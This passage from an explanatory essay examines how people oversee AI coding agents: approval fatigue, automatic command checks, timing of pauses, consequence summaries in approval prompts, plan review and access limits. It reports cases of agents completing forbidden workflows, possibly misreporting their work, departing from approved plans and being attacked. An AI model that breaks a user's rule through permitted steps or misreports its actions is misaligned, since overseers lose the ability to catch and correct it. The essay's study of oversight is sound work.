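The last three states look the same to the driver, so even a driver who understood the system perfectly would have to remember what they had done earlier to know what would happen next. A light that showed when the cruise control was waiting to take over would remove the problem without making the system less capable.

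The same method would work for an AI agent's settings. It could have revealed the Codex app's hidden permission setting, described in the last section, because the screen looked the same in either mode. But like a manual, it can't cover everything an agent might do.

### Approval prompts wear people out

The most common control on an agent is a prompt asking the operator to approve its next action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users have stopped reading the prompts.

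Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

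An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of how long the session had lasted. This check is now the default on most of Anthropic's plans, so the company had an interest in the result. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. But greater care probably wouldn't close such a large gap.

Like flight envelope protection in airliners, the automatic check makes the agent safer without helping its operator understand or predict what it will do. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval from the user, who by then may be out of practice at judging commands.

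### Choosing when to ask

Fewer, better-timed prompts might hold people's attention for longer. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a mathematical model to choose when an agent should pause. For each stretch of work between two pauses, the calculation is roughly:

*expected time = time to check the work + chance of an error × average time to find, explain and redo the faulty part*

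Suppose a job has ten steps of 20 seconds each, and the agent makes a mistake in step 2 that spoils everything after it. If the operator checks only at the end, the agent must redo nine steps, which takes 180 seconds. If the operator also checks after step 5, the agent must redo only four, which takes 80 seconds. But if the mistake is in step 9, the agent redoes two steps either way, and the extra check only wastes time. The model accounts for these possibilities and calculates which pauses minimise the expected total time.

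Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the model's pauses, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when people checked only at the end. The pauses shortened tasks by about 29% when the mistake came early, but lengthened them by 4.5% when it came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the pauses.

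The simulated agent got each step right only 87.5% to 93% of the time, and six of each person's seven tasks contained a mistake. A more reliable agent would need fewer pauses, so the saving would probably be smaller. The model is also based only on time, so it is unsuitable for deciding when to check a payment or a permanent deletion. Zhou and colleagues suggest that such actions might need a mandatory check, however reliable the agent seems.

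### Showing consequences instead of commands

Even an attentive operator can approve a harmful action if the approval prompt leaves out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's rule.

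The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each person saw one of four kinds of prompt. The fullest prompt restated the user's original rule and summarised the consequence, for example by saying that the attachment contained data from the full invoices.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
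|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Action, original rule and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The summary may have helped further, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version.

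The better prompts took about twice as long to read as the short description, and people found them more demanding. An operator who sees 100 of them a day might soon start skimming. The volunteers also had reason to stay alert because half the requests were unsafe. That may partly explain why even those with the short description caught far more than Anthropic's testers did.

A summary can also be wrong or incomplete. Hossain and colleagues based theirs on a separate record of the agent's actions so that the agent couldn't misreport its work. In a test without human participants, the software that kept this record detected 89.2% of violations. The summary would omit the rest, and an operator who trusted it might approve them more readily than with no summary. The researchers cite an earlier experiment in which a display helped people find an agent's mistakes faster but also made them more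 confident when they were wrong.

Watching the agent continuously also has drawbacks. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), people supervised an agent on websites designed to manipulate visitors, for example with pre-ticked boxes. Their supervision helped the agent avoid more of these tricks, but it tired them mentally and narrowed their attention.

### Plans, questions and undo

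Operators could also review an agent's plan before it starts. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they seem to read plans more critically. A plan is closer to what the operator cares about, and rejecting it wastes little work because the agent hasn't started the task. But these figures don't establish whether reviewing plans prevents surprises, since people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and an agent may depart from an approved plan.

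An agent can also ask for clarification when a request is unclear. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code does this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stops to ask more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic warns that some of these questions may be unnecessary or badly timed, and it didn't measure whether they improved results. Inviting a model to ask for help can make a large difference, as it did for OpenAI's models on the impossible coding tasks described earlier.

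If an action is easy to undo, the operator doesn't have to predict it or catch it in time. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using Claude, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible ones, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions, and nearly half of them were in software engineering, where tools for restoring earlier versions are common. An agent that runs someone's email would probably take irreversible actions more often.

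If the 0.8% figure held for an agent that took 2,000 actions a week, only about 16 of them would be irreversible. Asking for approval only before those 16 would spare the operator nearly 2,000 prompts and leave more attention for each decision. This depends on the agent's software correctly recognising which actions are irreversible. The operator would still have to notice reversible mistakes before later work builds on them.

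### Which remedies last?

More capable models should ask better clarifying questions, because they can better recognise when a request has two plausible meanings. Their explanations may improve too, but GPT-4's explanations mainly raised people's confidence, and future ones will have to do more than that. Automatic checks can also improve with the models that run them. Anthropic strengthened its check after outside testers attacked it, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

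Approving every step becomes less practical as jobs get longer. Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Experienced Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users, but they interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may be supervising differently, though the figures don't show how many mistakes they miss.

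Longer jobs can also cancel out gains in reliability. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step job without a mistake about 35% of the time. If its successor gets each step right 99% of the time but takes on jobs of 100 steps, it completes about 37% of them without a mistake. Each job is about as likely as before to contain a mistake, but the operator has ten times as many steps to search.

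Limits on what an agent can access, such as the narrower token that would have saved PocketOS's database, don't weaken in this way, because they don't depend on the operator's attention or the length of the job. But someone has to decide in advance what the agent will need, and each new kind of work may require another permission.
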